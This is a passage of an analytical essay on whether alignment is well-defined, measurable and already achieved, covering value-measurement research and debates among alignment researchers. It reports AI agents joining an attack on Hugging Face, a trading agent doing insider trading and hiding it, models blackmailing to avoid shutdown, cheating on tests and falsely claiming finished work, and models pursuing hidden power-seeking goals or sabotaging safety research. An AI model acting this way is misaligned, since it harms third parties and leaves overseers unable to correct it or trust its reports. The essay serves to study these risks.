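They also conclude that no single ideal could unite the three concepts, since the same change can serve one and damage another, but this doesn't follow. A drug can help the heart and harm the kidneys, but both organs matter to health, and doctors weigh one effect against the other. People could weigh the three kinds of alignment in the same way. The example does show that "this method improves alignment" is a poor way to report a result, just as "this drug improves health" would be a poor way to describe a drug that also harms the kidneys.

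Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, counts six problems that go by the name:

1. preventing AI agents from taking over
2. making AI reasoning intelligible to people
3. getting AI to solve problems as specified
4. protecting human agency
5. teaching AI agents a human utility function, which scores outcomes by how much people value them
6. securing good long-term outcomes for society

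Jha's unpublished writing inspired this essay, so the two critiques are not independent.

Grietzer thinks the word "alignment" does more harm by hiding people's theories than by causing misunderstandings. Anyone who calls one of the six "the alignment problem" is assuming something about how it relates to the other five. For example, many AI researchers count making a model better at its tasks as alignment work, while people worried about takeover dismiss this as ordinary product improvement with a safety label. To make progress, both sides would have to explain how they think task reliability affects the risk of takeover, a step that is easy to skip when they use the same word.

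Another such theory is that the main difficulty is teaching AI what people value. Grietzer points out that we are kind and helpful to our friends without knowing everything they care about, so complete knowledge of someone's values isn't necessary for treating her well. It isn't sufficient either, because a system could understand what she values and not care.

One reader replied that broad labels are still useful. Somebody who studies ethics might be working out how to allocate donated organs or asking whether moral claims can be true. The label "ethics" doesn't settle which, but it is more informative than "philosophy". This seems right about the name of a field, but the pharmacy's 94% is meant to be a result, so the reply doesn't justify it.

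### What two reviews of the research found

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 172 papers published up to November 2023 and found that their definitions of value alignment were diverse and often shallow. Some papers gave no definition. Others defined alignment as coordinating a machine's objective function with a person's, and one defined it in terms of preferences between norms.

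The review may understate the problem, because it was limited to papers that tried to define value alignment. But only one person coded the passages, and another reader might have found fewer of the definitions shallow.

McKinlay and colleagues propose their own definition of value alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI agents. The process aims to express abstract values and put them into practice in different contexts, while managing the limits of both parties and the conflicting demands of different groups. This definition describes the work well, but it isn't operational, because it doesn't specify what an engineer should observe to tell whether the process is succeeding.

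*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined what 94 papers on value alignment assume about values. It found that 79% neither defined nor described values, although 90% treated them as measurable, so many of the papers must have treated values as measurable without saying what they were. It also found that 82% of the papers used preferences to stand in for values, and 91% didn't say which group of people held the values.

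The figure for preferences probably doesn't hold for alignment research as a whole. Smart and colleagues sampled papers that cite at least one of four influential works, which are mostly about training models on human feedback. Papers that build on such work are likely to use preferences.

The annotators also had trouble applying their own categories. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but two people who each answered "no" at random 79% of the time would agree about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²). The annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing. Smart and colleagues report an overall agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen rates they list average about 70%.

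This casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the general finding. If most of the papers had contained a clear definition, the annotators would rarely have disagreed.

Loose use of the term can affect public decisions. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its constitutional AI was value-aligned. They say nobody had independently evaluated the claim. An official could fairly have raised two of the four complaints by asking what the models were aligned with and how the company knew.

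### Grossmann's dilemma

One response is to define alignment more carefully. People can judge whether a system is misaligned by the outcomes it produces or by its deviation from a target, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, by Gerrit Grossmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that both approaches have problems.

Judging alignment by outcomes makes it hard to test. Nobody can observe a developer's intention directly, and "intention" could mean her instruction, her broader goal or an outcome she would have endorsed. After almost any disaster, somebody can therefore say that the result was unintended and the system misaligned, and no evidence could count against that explanation. Outcomes also depend on luck, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may never have an opportunity to cause any.

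Grossmann imagines an AI system that, in 2000, invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system might reasonably have counted as aligned. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, someone who judged only by outcomes could say that the system had been misaligned all along. That judgment would also depend on when it was made, because the invention might look harmless in 2010, disastrous in 2040 and beneficial in 2080, although the system had not changed.

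Grossmann's answer comes from negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. If people set the target before the system acts, they can test whether it complied. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 is a clear case. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but recommended continuing, partly because its peers were doing the same. Investigators could call this misalignment without knowing how much damage the attack had done.

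This separates whether a system is aligned from whether a consequentialist thinks the outcome was good. She can wish nobody had invented the transformer and still say the system in the example was aligned.

Even when a target is fixed in advance, it may be unclear what a system should have foreseen. In another of Grossmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to a target, and nobody has noticed that a pathogen in the wild relies on a closely related interaction. It would be unfair to blame the system for missing what nobody knew, but the system might have been able to look for such risks. Courts deal with similar questions by asking how much care a reasonable person would have taken. That standard is also unclear at the margins, but courts still decide most cases.

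The other option is to judge a system by its target, but Grossmann objects that people disagree about the target and that it changes. Even removing bias from a language system requires deciding which associations count as bias. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the link between "receptionist" and women from a model of word meanings but kept the link between "queen" and women. Grossmann also points out that views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have shifted over a few decades.

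However, people can test something against a target that they dispute and expect to change. Tax software is correct if it follows this year's tax law, even if many people hate the law and parliament will soon amend it. The tester only has to say which year's law she used. Similarly, someone who despises a company's rules can check the claim that an assistant followed the March version of them in 98% of conversations, though this wouldn't show whether the rules are good.

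Grossmann accepts that systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. His dilemma is therefore a problem for the claim that a system is "aligned with human values" when nobody has said which values or whose. It is much less of a problem for research that specifies a target and a date.

### Whether disputed concepts can be studied

People study health even though its boundaries are blurred. Doctors disagree about whether obesity is a disease and when grief becomes an illness, but they agree that cholera is a disease, and they learned to treat it without settling the other questions. Psychologists disagree even more about what intelligence is, but they can still study why some people solve problems faster than others.

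The comparison with health proves less than it seems to, because some broad concepts turn out to be unhelpful. Doctors once diagnosed hysteria in patients with fits, paralysis or low spirits, but later attributed these symptoms to several different conditions. Grietzer in effect suspects that "alignment" is more like hysteria than like health. Researchers can guard against this by studying the narrower problems under their own names. If those problems turn out to share a cause or a solution, that would justify using the broad term.

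Researchers can start with words most people would agree about, such as "receptionist" and "queen", and leave harder ones, such as "midwife", until later. But a test made only of clear cases may be too easy. McKinlay and colleagues describe a game in which an agent learns to put a bag of rubbish in the bin instead of throwing it in another agent's path. They point out that the game has no other behaviour that a reasonable person might call aligned. A system could pass such a test and still be no help to a family arguing about whether their grandmother may go out alone.

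A test with several defensible answers is hard to score. Researchers could state the target and score the system's behavior against it, or report what the system did and let readers apply their own standards. Clear cases are a sensible place to start, because a system that fails on them is unlikely to do well on unclear ones.

### How Schwartz measures what people value

Even a well-defined target is of little use if nobody can measure how closely an agent matches it. Human values seem at least as hard to measure as anything in a machine, but psychologists have been trying for decades. One of them, Shalom Schwartz, proposed ten basic values in 1992 and expanded the list in 2012 to nineteen, including tradition, hedonism, humility and caring for nature. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, a woman who leaves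 the family farm to travel may satisfy her desire for independence, but probably not her desire for security.

*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* describes the current questionnaire. People read 57 short descriptions of someone of their own gender, such as "It is important to her to care for nature". They rate how similar they are to each person described, from 1 (not at all like me) to 6 (very much like me), and researchers average the answers for each value.

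With nineteen values, that is three statements per value. If the three measure the same thing, people should answer them similarly. Researchers measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is usually between 0 and 1. In *An Empirical Comparison*, alpha ranged from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for caring for nature. If *r* is the average correlation between the statements, alpha for three statements is roughly 3*r*/(1 + 2*r*). This implies an average correlation of about 0.32 for the humility statements and 0.69 for the nature ones.

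The questionnaire works fairly well across cultures. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested 32 language versions of it on 53,472 people. It reliably measured fifteen of the nineteen values in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most groups. But *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* notes that attempts to validate Schwartz's theory in Chinese populations have had inconsistent results.

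Comparing averages between countries is harder than measuring values within each one. Suppose people in two countries care about tradition equally, but people in one of them think it immodest to call themselves "very much like" anyone admirable. If they mark every statement half a point lower, their average will drop by half a point, and a careless researcher will report that they care less about tradition. She could still find out whether people within each country who value tradition more also go to church more often, because taking half a point off the score of everyone in a country doesn't change who scores higher there.

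Researchers found a problem of this kind in the shorter, 21-statement version used in the European Social Survey. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, earlier studies could separate only seven values in the answers. A change in any of those seven affected people's answers similarly across countries. But the studies couldn't establish that people in different countries who held a value equally strongly would give the same answers, so comparisons of national averages may not mean much.

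*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that individuals differ substantially in their values, but that most societies rank them in a similar order on average. People may therefore disagree less about values than the complaint about disputed targets suggests. But they can agree on a value and disagree about what it requires. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* mentions that people in Turkey give equality as much importance as people elsewhere do, but give less to equality between men and women. A developer who aligned a model with "equality" because everyone approved of it would still have to decide what the model should say to a father who wants to send only his sons to university.

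### From stated values to conduct

Stated values predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* describes a study by Bardi and Schwartz in which valuing tradition was strongly related to traditional behaviour, but valuing security was only marginally related to behaviour that serves security, perhaps because almost everyone does things like locking the front door, however much they value security.

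The questionnaire accounts for some of the weakness, because an inconsistent measure makes any relationship look weaker than it is. Suppose the true correlation between valuing humility and behaving humbly were 0.5. With a questionnaire reliability of 0.59, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of 0.5 × √0.59, or about 0.38, even if they measured the behaviour perfectly.

Values may also affect conduct indirectly. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes an experiment in which people chose between two courses of action in imaginary situations. Their values were related to their choices, but this relation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how attractive each person found the options. The values may still have influenced the choices by making one option seem more attractive.

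Researchers often measure the behaviour by self-report too. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* has people report what they do in daily life, sometimes at the time and sometimes afterwards. People are less likely to forget what they did when they report it at the time, but they can still describe themselves as kinder than they were.

Schwartz's survey also measures priorities, not alignment, since no answer counts as wrong. To measure alignment, researchers would have to compare a person's stated priorities with a target, such as how she spends her weekends or the priorities of the community she has joined. McKinlay and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for machines, testing whether an AI system can reproduce a person's values as psychologists have measured them. This would test how well the system understood her values,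 but a system could reproduce her scores on all nineteen and still lie to her.

### What a test of models leaves out

Behavioural tests instead start from what models do. Li and colleagues, whose test produced the falsified patient records, fixed the rules before the agents acted, so their test avoids the problem of judging by outcomes. It also records behaviour, which is better evidence than the self-descriptions that Taubenfeld and colleagues found unreliable.

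The test covers only one kind of misconduct, breaking a rule under pressure to perform. It doesn't measure whether a model flatters lonely people or gives worse advice to the poor. It also doesn't assess whether the rules are good, so an agent with a perfect score could work faithfully for a fraudulent company that had written its own rules.

A model's score may also reflect what it learned about tests in training. Grossmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on texts describing evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Some of their apparent safety may therefore have come from learning how evaluations work. The study doesn't show that this happened in Li and colleagues' test, but it gives a reason to check. Questionnaires about human values may have a similar problem, because people know a researcher will read their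 answers.

Doctors trust blood pressure readings partly because high readings predict strokes. A test of alignment needs similar evidence that models that score badly also cause more trouble in ordinary use. Without that evidence, a precise score may measure the wrong thing. For instance, the misalignment score of Kierans and colleagues is exact, but anyone can lower it by adding machines that agree with the majority.

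McKinlay and colleagues found no reliable baseline scenarios in the papers they reviewed. Researchers usually invented a new simulation or reused one of their own, so nobody could properly compare methods. Tests run on many models, like that of Li and colleagues, have since made models easier to compare. But checking scores against ordinary use is still difficult, because developers often replace a model within months. People change more slowly than that, and Schwartz's theory had been in use for almost thirty years when the 49-group study appeared.

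### Which complaints survive

The complaint about ambiguity is valid for claims like the pharmacy's 94%, but more specific words would answer it. It is a weaker objection to the study of human alignment, because people already have those words. An employer usually asks whether an applicant is honest, obedient or law-abiding rather than "aligned", and she knows that an obedient accountant may not be honest. AI researchers would often be clearer if they used the same words for some of what they test.

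Vague boundaries are a weak reason not to study alignment in people or machines. Researchers can study dishonesty and pushiness as matters of degree, even though no exact number of lies makes someone a liar or of product suggestions makes an assistant pushy.

The objection that people dispute the target also applies equally to human and AI alignment. Parents disagree about how obedient children should be, but psychologists can still find out which ways of raising them produce obedience. Anyone who refuses to study AI alignment because people dispute its target should also refuse to study moral education. The dispute is more urgent in practice for AI, because two families can raise their children differently, while a developer's decision may apply to millions of users at once. This makes it more important to choose the target carefully, but it doesn't make it harder to test whether a system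 meets that target.

The complaint about measurement is the strongest of the four, and it affects people and machines differently. Models are easier to test than people, but researchers know less about what a model's score means outside the test. They have decades of evidence about which questions work for people, but they still can't predict conduct well from stated values. These problems are a good reason to distrust a single figure for how aligned a person or a model is, but not to stop studying alignment, because researchers can only find out which measures work by testing them.

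## The objection that alignment is already largely achieved

Some people accept that researchers can study alignment, but think the results are already good enough to stop worrying. They may mean that most people already live by shared norms, that current AI systems mostly do what their users intend, or that more capable systems will do so too. Each claim needs its own evidence, because honesty among people is not evidence that a chatbot is honest, and a chatbot that gives sound tax advice might behave very differently if it ran the tax office.

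### 17,303 lost wallets

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) tested what people do with a stranger's property when they could easily keep it. Their assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. An assistant would take a wallet to the counter of a bank, museum, post office, hotel or police station, say he had found it in the street, ask the employee to take care of it, and leave without giving contact details.

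Each wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a shopping list and three business cards that gave the owner's email address. Some also contained the local equivalent of $13.45. Within 100 days, employees had written to the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Wallets with money had the higher rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also put $94.15 in some wallets, and the combined rates were 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there.

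Few people expect this. In a survey, 299 people predicted the American results, guessing on average that employees would report 73% of the empty wallets but only 55% of the fullest ones. A group of 279 academic economists also expected a fall, though a small one.

Cohn and colleagues think two motives explain the pattern. One is concern for the owner. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key than one with the same money and no key, and a key is useful only to its owner. The other is reluctance to see oneself as a thief. In surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

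Not every unreported wallet was stolen. Employees failed to report 60% of the wallets without money, though they had little to gain from keeping a stranger's shopping list. Presumably many of them forgot or couldn't be bothered. The experiment may also overstate people's honesty. Ethics Unwrapped's *lost wallet found honesty* points out that the assistant seemed to have just behaved honestly himself, which may have prompted the employee to do the same.

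Average rates by country ranged from 14% to 76%, and national income didn't explain most of the difference. By this measure, the claim that most people go to some trouble to return a stranger's property is true in only some countries.

### Honest clerks and large thefts

Cohn and colleagues also cite an estimate that corruption and other illicit financial flows cost developing countries up to $1.3 trillion a year, about the size of the Australian economy. The estimate is old and doesn't separate corruption from the other flows, but even a tenth of that amount would be a large failure.

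Widespread honesty and large-scale corruption can exist together because some people control much more money than others. Suppose 990 of a ministry's 1,000 officials never take a bribe, but the other ten award $200 million of building contracts a year and pocket 10% of the value. Anyone who left a wallet at the front desk would probably get it back, but the public would still lose $20 million a year.

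War is a different kind of failure, because each side may be full of people who live by shared norms that don't cover the people on the other side. An army can hardly fight unless its soldiers follow orders, share supplies and take risks for one another. The argument that everyday cooperation proves human alignment is largely achieved is therefore right about how neighbours treat one another, but not about how countries do.

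It is also unclear how much everyday order depends on enforcement. Cohn and colleagues tested whether security cameras, other people in the room or American states' laws on lost property could explain why employees reported fuller wallets more often, and found that they couldn't. This is good evidence that fear of punishment doesn't cause the difference in reporting rates between full and empty wallets. It is weaker evidence about why employees report wallets at all, since an employee may expect her manager to ask about any wallet, full or empty.

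In the public goods experiments, by contrast, contributions fell to low levels when players couldn't punish one another. One likely reason is that a person who returns a wallet gives up the same amount whatever other people do, while a player who contributes to a common pool loses out if the others keep their money. Most people may need little enforcement to be honest themselves, but a lot to keep cooperating with people who cheat. Taxes, and most other things a society has to do together, are more like the common pool than the wallet.

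### Whether human success carries over to machines

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose drew on how people acquire values to argue for optimism about AI, and put the risk of human extinction from it at about 1%. They found it striking that most children absorb their culture's values fairly well, even though parents have only the crude tools of example, reward and punishment. Developers can read and adjust every connection in a network, so Pope and Belrose expected them to do better than parents. They admitted that many people are selfish when they can get away with it.

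Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, replies that Pope and Belrose credit parents with something evolution did. He thinks children have innate drives that make them want to fit in and care about others. To him, saying that we shape children into kind adults sounds almost as absurd as saying that we shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. If he is right, we can learn little from the success of upbringing about how to train a machine that lacks those drives.

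Byrnes argues that preference training doesn't supply the drives either, because it copies the preferences of adults. What makes a baby laugh is very different from her sense of humour at forty, and a model trained on adults' ratings learns only the adult sense of humour. Developers may not mind if they want the model to follow adult preferences.

Byrnes probably gives upbringing too little credit. Drives that all people share can't easily explain why employees reported 76% of the wallets in one country and 14% in another. Culture and institutions must explain some of the difference, and people can change both. But this dispute is about where human values come from, and we can find out how present AI models behave without settling it.

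### The optimists' evidence about present models

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso (2025) had given his reasons a month earlier in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, saying that models are on the whole getting better at following their developers' intentions as training becomes more intense. Older theories predicted that intense training on a proxy would instead produce a system with aims nobody wanted.

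One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is an experiment in which a ChatGPT-powered trading agent received a tip about a merger, with a warning that using it might be insider trading. Other messages told the agent that the firm was in trouble and everyone was counting on it. The agent bought the shares and then covered up what it had done. The rate of this behaviour fell almost to 0% when the researchers added instructions that strongly discouraged it, and rose almost to 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He concludes that the agent was trying to please a boss who seemed to want an illegal trade that the boss could later deny ordering.

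This interpretation may well be right, but it only defends the agent's direct alignment. Everyone who traded with the firm had reason to want an agent that refused. An employee who breaks the law whenever her manager hints that she should is doing what he intends, but few people would call her well behaved.

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) gives stronger evidence for the objection, despite its title. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, was worried in early 2025 because the first models to receive a lot of reinforcement learning behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and in tests most of these models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about this that he now says "didn't age well".

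Leike changed his mind mainly because of automated audits. In these audits, one AI model tries to get the tested model to misbehave in a given scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the tested model could prevent by harming someone. Another model then judges the transcript. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Blackmail and similar behaviour fell to essentially zero after Anthropic added fairly simple training material aimed at it.

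A sceptic will ask whether the models had learned to recognise the tests. Anthropic looked inside its models for signs of this and found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more suspicious that it was being tested. After the researchers removed the data, the model was less suspicious and also behaved better. If it had been behaving well only because it suspected a test, we would expect its behaviour to get worse. This is stronger evidence against the sceptic's worry than a good test score alone, though it covers only the kinds of suspicion that researchers know how to detect.

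Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. Since the auditor and the judge are also AI models, they may overlook the same faults as the model they examine. He also says he can't say whether other companies' models recognise when they are being tested.

Even some of the people most worried about future AI think that current models are mostly aligned. Evan Hubinger (2025), who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, he thinks it would be close, but he would probably pick Claude. This is only a guess, because nobody knows how to work out what either would want. But it suggests that the average person's values are a lower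 standard than people tend to assume when they ask for AI to share human values.

### Work that nobody can easily check

Other researchers think even present models are badly aligned. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, bases this mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that they often stopped early on long, difficult tasks and claimed to have finished. He once asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, and it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. But when he asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted that it hadn't.

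Greenblatt says that if a human colleague behaved like this, he would consider them pathologically dishonest. He guesses that training rewarded work that looked complete, because the graders couldn't easily tell whether it was. He doesn't think the models have a secret plan. If his guess is right, the models are in the same position as the teacher whose school pays her for test scores.

Having another copy of the model review the work helped, but not reliably. Some reports convinced the reviewer that the model had succeeded when it had cheated, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating. Runs in which the model cheated could also look better than honest ones, so a manager who kept the most impressive reports would tend to select for cheating.

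This is one expert's experience, and Greenblatt says his tasks were much harder than typical ones. He thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on similarly difficult tasks. He was much less hopeful about work that experts often disagree about.

Leike and Greenblatt can both be right, because they looked for different faults. An audit can show that a model no longer blackmails anyone, but that model may still do half a task and report it as finished. The claim that current systems mostly do what their users intend is therefore best supported for short tasks whose results are easy to check. For other tasks, a user's satisfaction is weak evidence, since she may not have noticed what is missing.

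A more serious incident occurred in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that METR described this as a misalignment incident. The agents were in a test of hacking skills, so the incident doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant misbehaves. But more than half the agents present took part, so the failure wasn't a rare slip by one of them.

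It also weakens Garriga-Alonso's interpretation of the trading experiment, which was that models behave well once they know what people want. The agent that called the attack out of scope understood the intention well enough, but still recommended the attack.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, which counts against the claim that developers already know how to make models that do what people intend. An optimist can fairly say that the tests worked, because the company found the problem before the public did, but that point concerns the company's precautions.

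### Whether the next model will behave as well

The optimists' argument about more capable systems resembles a proof by induction. In the discussion below Hubinger's essay, Garriga-Alonso argues that an aligned model can help developers align the next one, which will be only slightly smarter. For most of its training, the new model will be less capable than the old one, so the old one can supervise it while its values form. The new model then helps align its own successor. If something goes wrong, developers can learn from it, as engineers do when a bridge falls.

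The argument works only if every handover succeeds or any failure can be repaired. Suppose each handover has a 95% chance of success and nobody can repair a failure. The chance that ten handovers all succeed is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per handover, it is about 90%. The induction therefore depends on how likely engineers are to notice a bad step in time, and Hubinger doubts that they will.

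Hubinger points out that developers can currently tell whether a model behaved badly by reading what it did. If a model becomes much smarter than its supervisors, they may read a record of its actions and miss the problem. They then couldn't reliably correct the model or check whether a correction had worked. He thinks researchers haven't really faced this difficulty yet, so their success so far is little evidence that they can overcome it.

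He also worries that a model may behave well for the wrong reasons. At the beginning of 2024 he listed three ways this could lead to catastrophe, and late in 2025 he compared them with what had happened.

| How a model could come to have bad aims | Hubinger's estimate of catastrophe in early 2024 | What he saw by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce them | 5–10% | It looks increasingly unlikely, and he now says 1–5% |
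| Later training brings out a bad character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | It has happened, but such characters were easy to detect |
| Training on long projects rewards gaining money and influence | 20–25% | Developers had done little training of this kind |

The last of these worries him most. Suppose developers train a model to run a company for years. Money, influence and staying in operation help with almost any long project, so the training would reward a model for pursuing them. A model with goals of its own might also realise that developers would change those goals if they knew about them, and behave well until training was over. Its scores would then be good whatever its goals were, so training would no longer correct them.

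Garriga-Alonso replies that such an agent is mathematically possible but that training doesn't produce one. Current models learned to think from human writing, and he expects that a model that has learned to accept correction will keep accepting it. He adds that, besides scores, developers can use other models to read a model's written reasoning and detectors to look for signs of lying in its internal activity. In one experiment he cites, Cundy and Gleave used such detectors during training and cut the rate of lies from 25% to 5%.

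Hubinger answers that this describes current models well, but the training he fears would push models strongly away from alignment. If only a model that seeks power can score highly, starting with a friendly model won't help unless it seeks power too. He puts the chance of catastrophe from each route below 50%, so he and Garriga-Alonso disagree more about whether the remaining risk justifies the work than about what is likely.

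Hubinger also explains why the comparison with bridges may fail. Unlike a fallen bridge, a misaligned model might help design the next one, if developers use it for safety research. Even if it couldn't take over the world, it could reverse the sign of a few experimental results to make a bad method look good, and arrange for its successor to share its aims. Garriga-Alonso thinks the previous model would have plenty of time to catch it.

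Part of the dispute is about how large the steps between models are. One measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Suppose this length goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight. The steps get larger in hours, which is Hubinger's reason for expecting supervision to get harder. Another participant in the discussion took roughly the view that the steps are equal, because each one doubles the length.

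Which measure matters depends on what supervisors can do. If a model can check work that takes twice as long as its own, it can always supervise its successor in this example. If it can only check work that takes up to three hours longer, supervision fails at the last step, when the gap is four hours. The figures for the length of tasks models can do don't measure supervision, so only experiments on supervision could show which of these is closer to the truth. Garriga-Alonso cites one in which people and weaker models successfully supervised a stronger model. He accepts that a proper test may have to wait for models that are smarter than people.

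Leike proposes a shorter route, in which developers only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. This model can then work out how to align a superintelligence. People could still read and judge its work, because alignment research is their own field.

The plan depends on trusting models to do research, where the evidence for trusting them is weakest. Leike says his team made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks that call for judgement and have no clear right answer. Research involves many such tasks, and Greenblatt found that models were at their worst on this kind of work. One reader of Leike's essay adds that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes. Copies of one model would make many of the same mistakes, so there might be no independent group to notice them.

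All this assumes that future systems will resemble current ones. Byrnes expects the most powerful systems to learn continuously, as brains do. Developers couldn't run the same test twice on such a system, because the first run would change it. Byrnes also doubts that training would reliably remove a secret wish from a brain-like machine, since a person can keep one for years without her brain removing it. If he is right about what comes next, today's success in aligning AI may not carry over.

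People who know this evidence well still reach very different conclusions. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. These estimates are subjective judgements about different outcomes, but even 5% is far too high to treat the problem as finished.

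### One failure in a million

A developer who rejects all these forecasts and relies on a low failure rate in actual use could still face many serious failures. At a rate of one per million requests, a model that answers a billion requests a day would have 1,000 serious failures a day.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the failures do and how easily people can undo it. People still rely on medicine even though doctors make more than a thousand mistakes a day. A thousand wrong restaurant bookings wouldn't matter much, but a thousand deleted company databases would be a crisis.

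The developer could add a monitor that checks each request. Suppose it catches 99% of the failures and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the good answers. It would catch 990 failures a day and miss ten, but it would also raise about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take roughly 2,100 people working eight-hour days. Most of them would rarely see a real failure, and they would probably start approving flagged answers without looking.

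Testing can't easily confirm such a low rate either. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million requests, a developer would need to run about three million realistic test requests without a failure.

Grossmann gives two reasons why the simple multiplication may understate the problem. A failure can spread if one agent copies a bad method to others, as seems to have happened with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Competition may also favour systems that get results by cutting corners, so the failure rate could rise. But developers can often fix a fault once they have seen it, which would bring the rate down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer, thinks companies can make AI safe but won't without regulation, because their systems would have to become millions of times safer to match the risk we accept from nuclear reactors.

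### What nobody can certify

Proving that a system is aligned would be better than counting its failures. Grossmann argues that nobody can prove this in general, even if everyone agrees on what the system should be aligned to. He relies partly on a result from the theory of computation, which has a short proof.

1. Suppose somebody writes a perfect checker that can read any program and tell whether it will ever delete the user's files.
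2. Take any program at all, and put it inside a new program that runs it where it can't touch the files. If the inner program ever finishes, the new program deletes the files.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when the inner program finishes, so the checker can now tell whether any program will ever finish.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every program. So the perfect checker can't exist.

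The same argument applies to almost any kind of harm, and to any AI system that can run arbitrary programs. Simpler systems are also hard to check. Grossmann cites proofs that checking even simple properties of an ordinary neural network belongs to a class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case.

These worst-case results rule out a checker that works on every program, but many particular programs are easy to check. For example, a calculator with no access to the files can't delete them. Engineers can also choose to build things they know how to check, or put an unchecked system behind a simple gate that lets through only approved commands. Grossmann argues that a general guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones.

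*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a related argument about systems that change themselves. It claims that people can check such a system at a single moment, but that no algorithm can extend the check to every change the system might make. Using a second AI to supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would itself need checking, and so would its own supervisor.

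If this is right, nobody can prove in advance that Garriga-Alonso's chain of models will stay aligned. But he never claimed to have a proof. He expects developers to examine each model as it arrives, which requires good evidence about that model rather than a method that works for every possible one.

Some researchers hope to get guarantees in a different way. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a formal description of what counts as safe, a model of the world, and a program that checks a system against both. Grossmann replies that the guarantee would only be as good as the description and the world model. A proof that a delivery company's robot never enters a road is worth little if the map leaves out a road. The proof would still rule out some failures, and the company could concentrate on keeping the map up to date.

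The lack of a certificate is most difficult for people who want alignment solved once and for all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to stop AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". If "solved" meant a general proof, the pause would never end. The institute could reasonably ask for less, such as strong evidence about a particular system, but would then have to say how much evidence is enough.

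Someone who says that alignment is *largely* achieved isn't claiming proof, so Grossmann's argument doesn't refute them. It does count against treating a good record as a reason to relax the checks. Countries appoint judges even though nobody can prove that a judge will never take a bribe. But they also let higher courts overturn judges' decisions and keep a way to remove judges, and they don't drop these precautions after a judge has been honest for ten years.
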